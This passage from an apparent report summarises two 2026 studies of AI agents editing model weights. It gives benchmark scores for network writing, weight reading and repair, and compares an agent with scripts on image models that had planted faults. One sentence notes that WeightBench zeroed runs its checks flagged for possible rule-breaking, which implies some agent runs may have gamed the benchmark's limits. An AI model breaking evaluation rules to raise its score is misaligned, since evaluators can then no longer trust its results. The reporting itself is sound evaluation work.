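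*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found weaker results on language models. The benchmark limits or forbids running the network and lowers the score if an edit harms other abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 for writing small networks from scratch and 0.74 for reading weights, but 0.40 for repairs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57 on the nine repair tasks it attempted. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. The three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling an impossible edit from a difficult one. The benchmark gave zero to every run that its checks flagged for possible rule-breaking, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. It did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

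An agent may be most useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults in image models, such as flipped filters or weights stored in the wrong order, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with ordinary repair scripts. A script written with knowledge of the faults and the agent's solutions repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. But on five unfamiliar types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The agent also left all 21 undamaged models alone. Its success depended heavily on the diagnosis. Correct diagnoses led to a repair in 115 of 124 cases, and wrong ones in none of 13.
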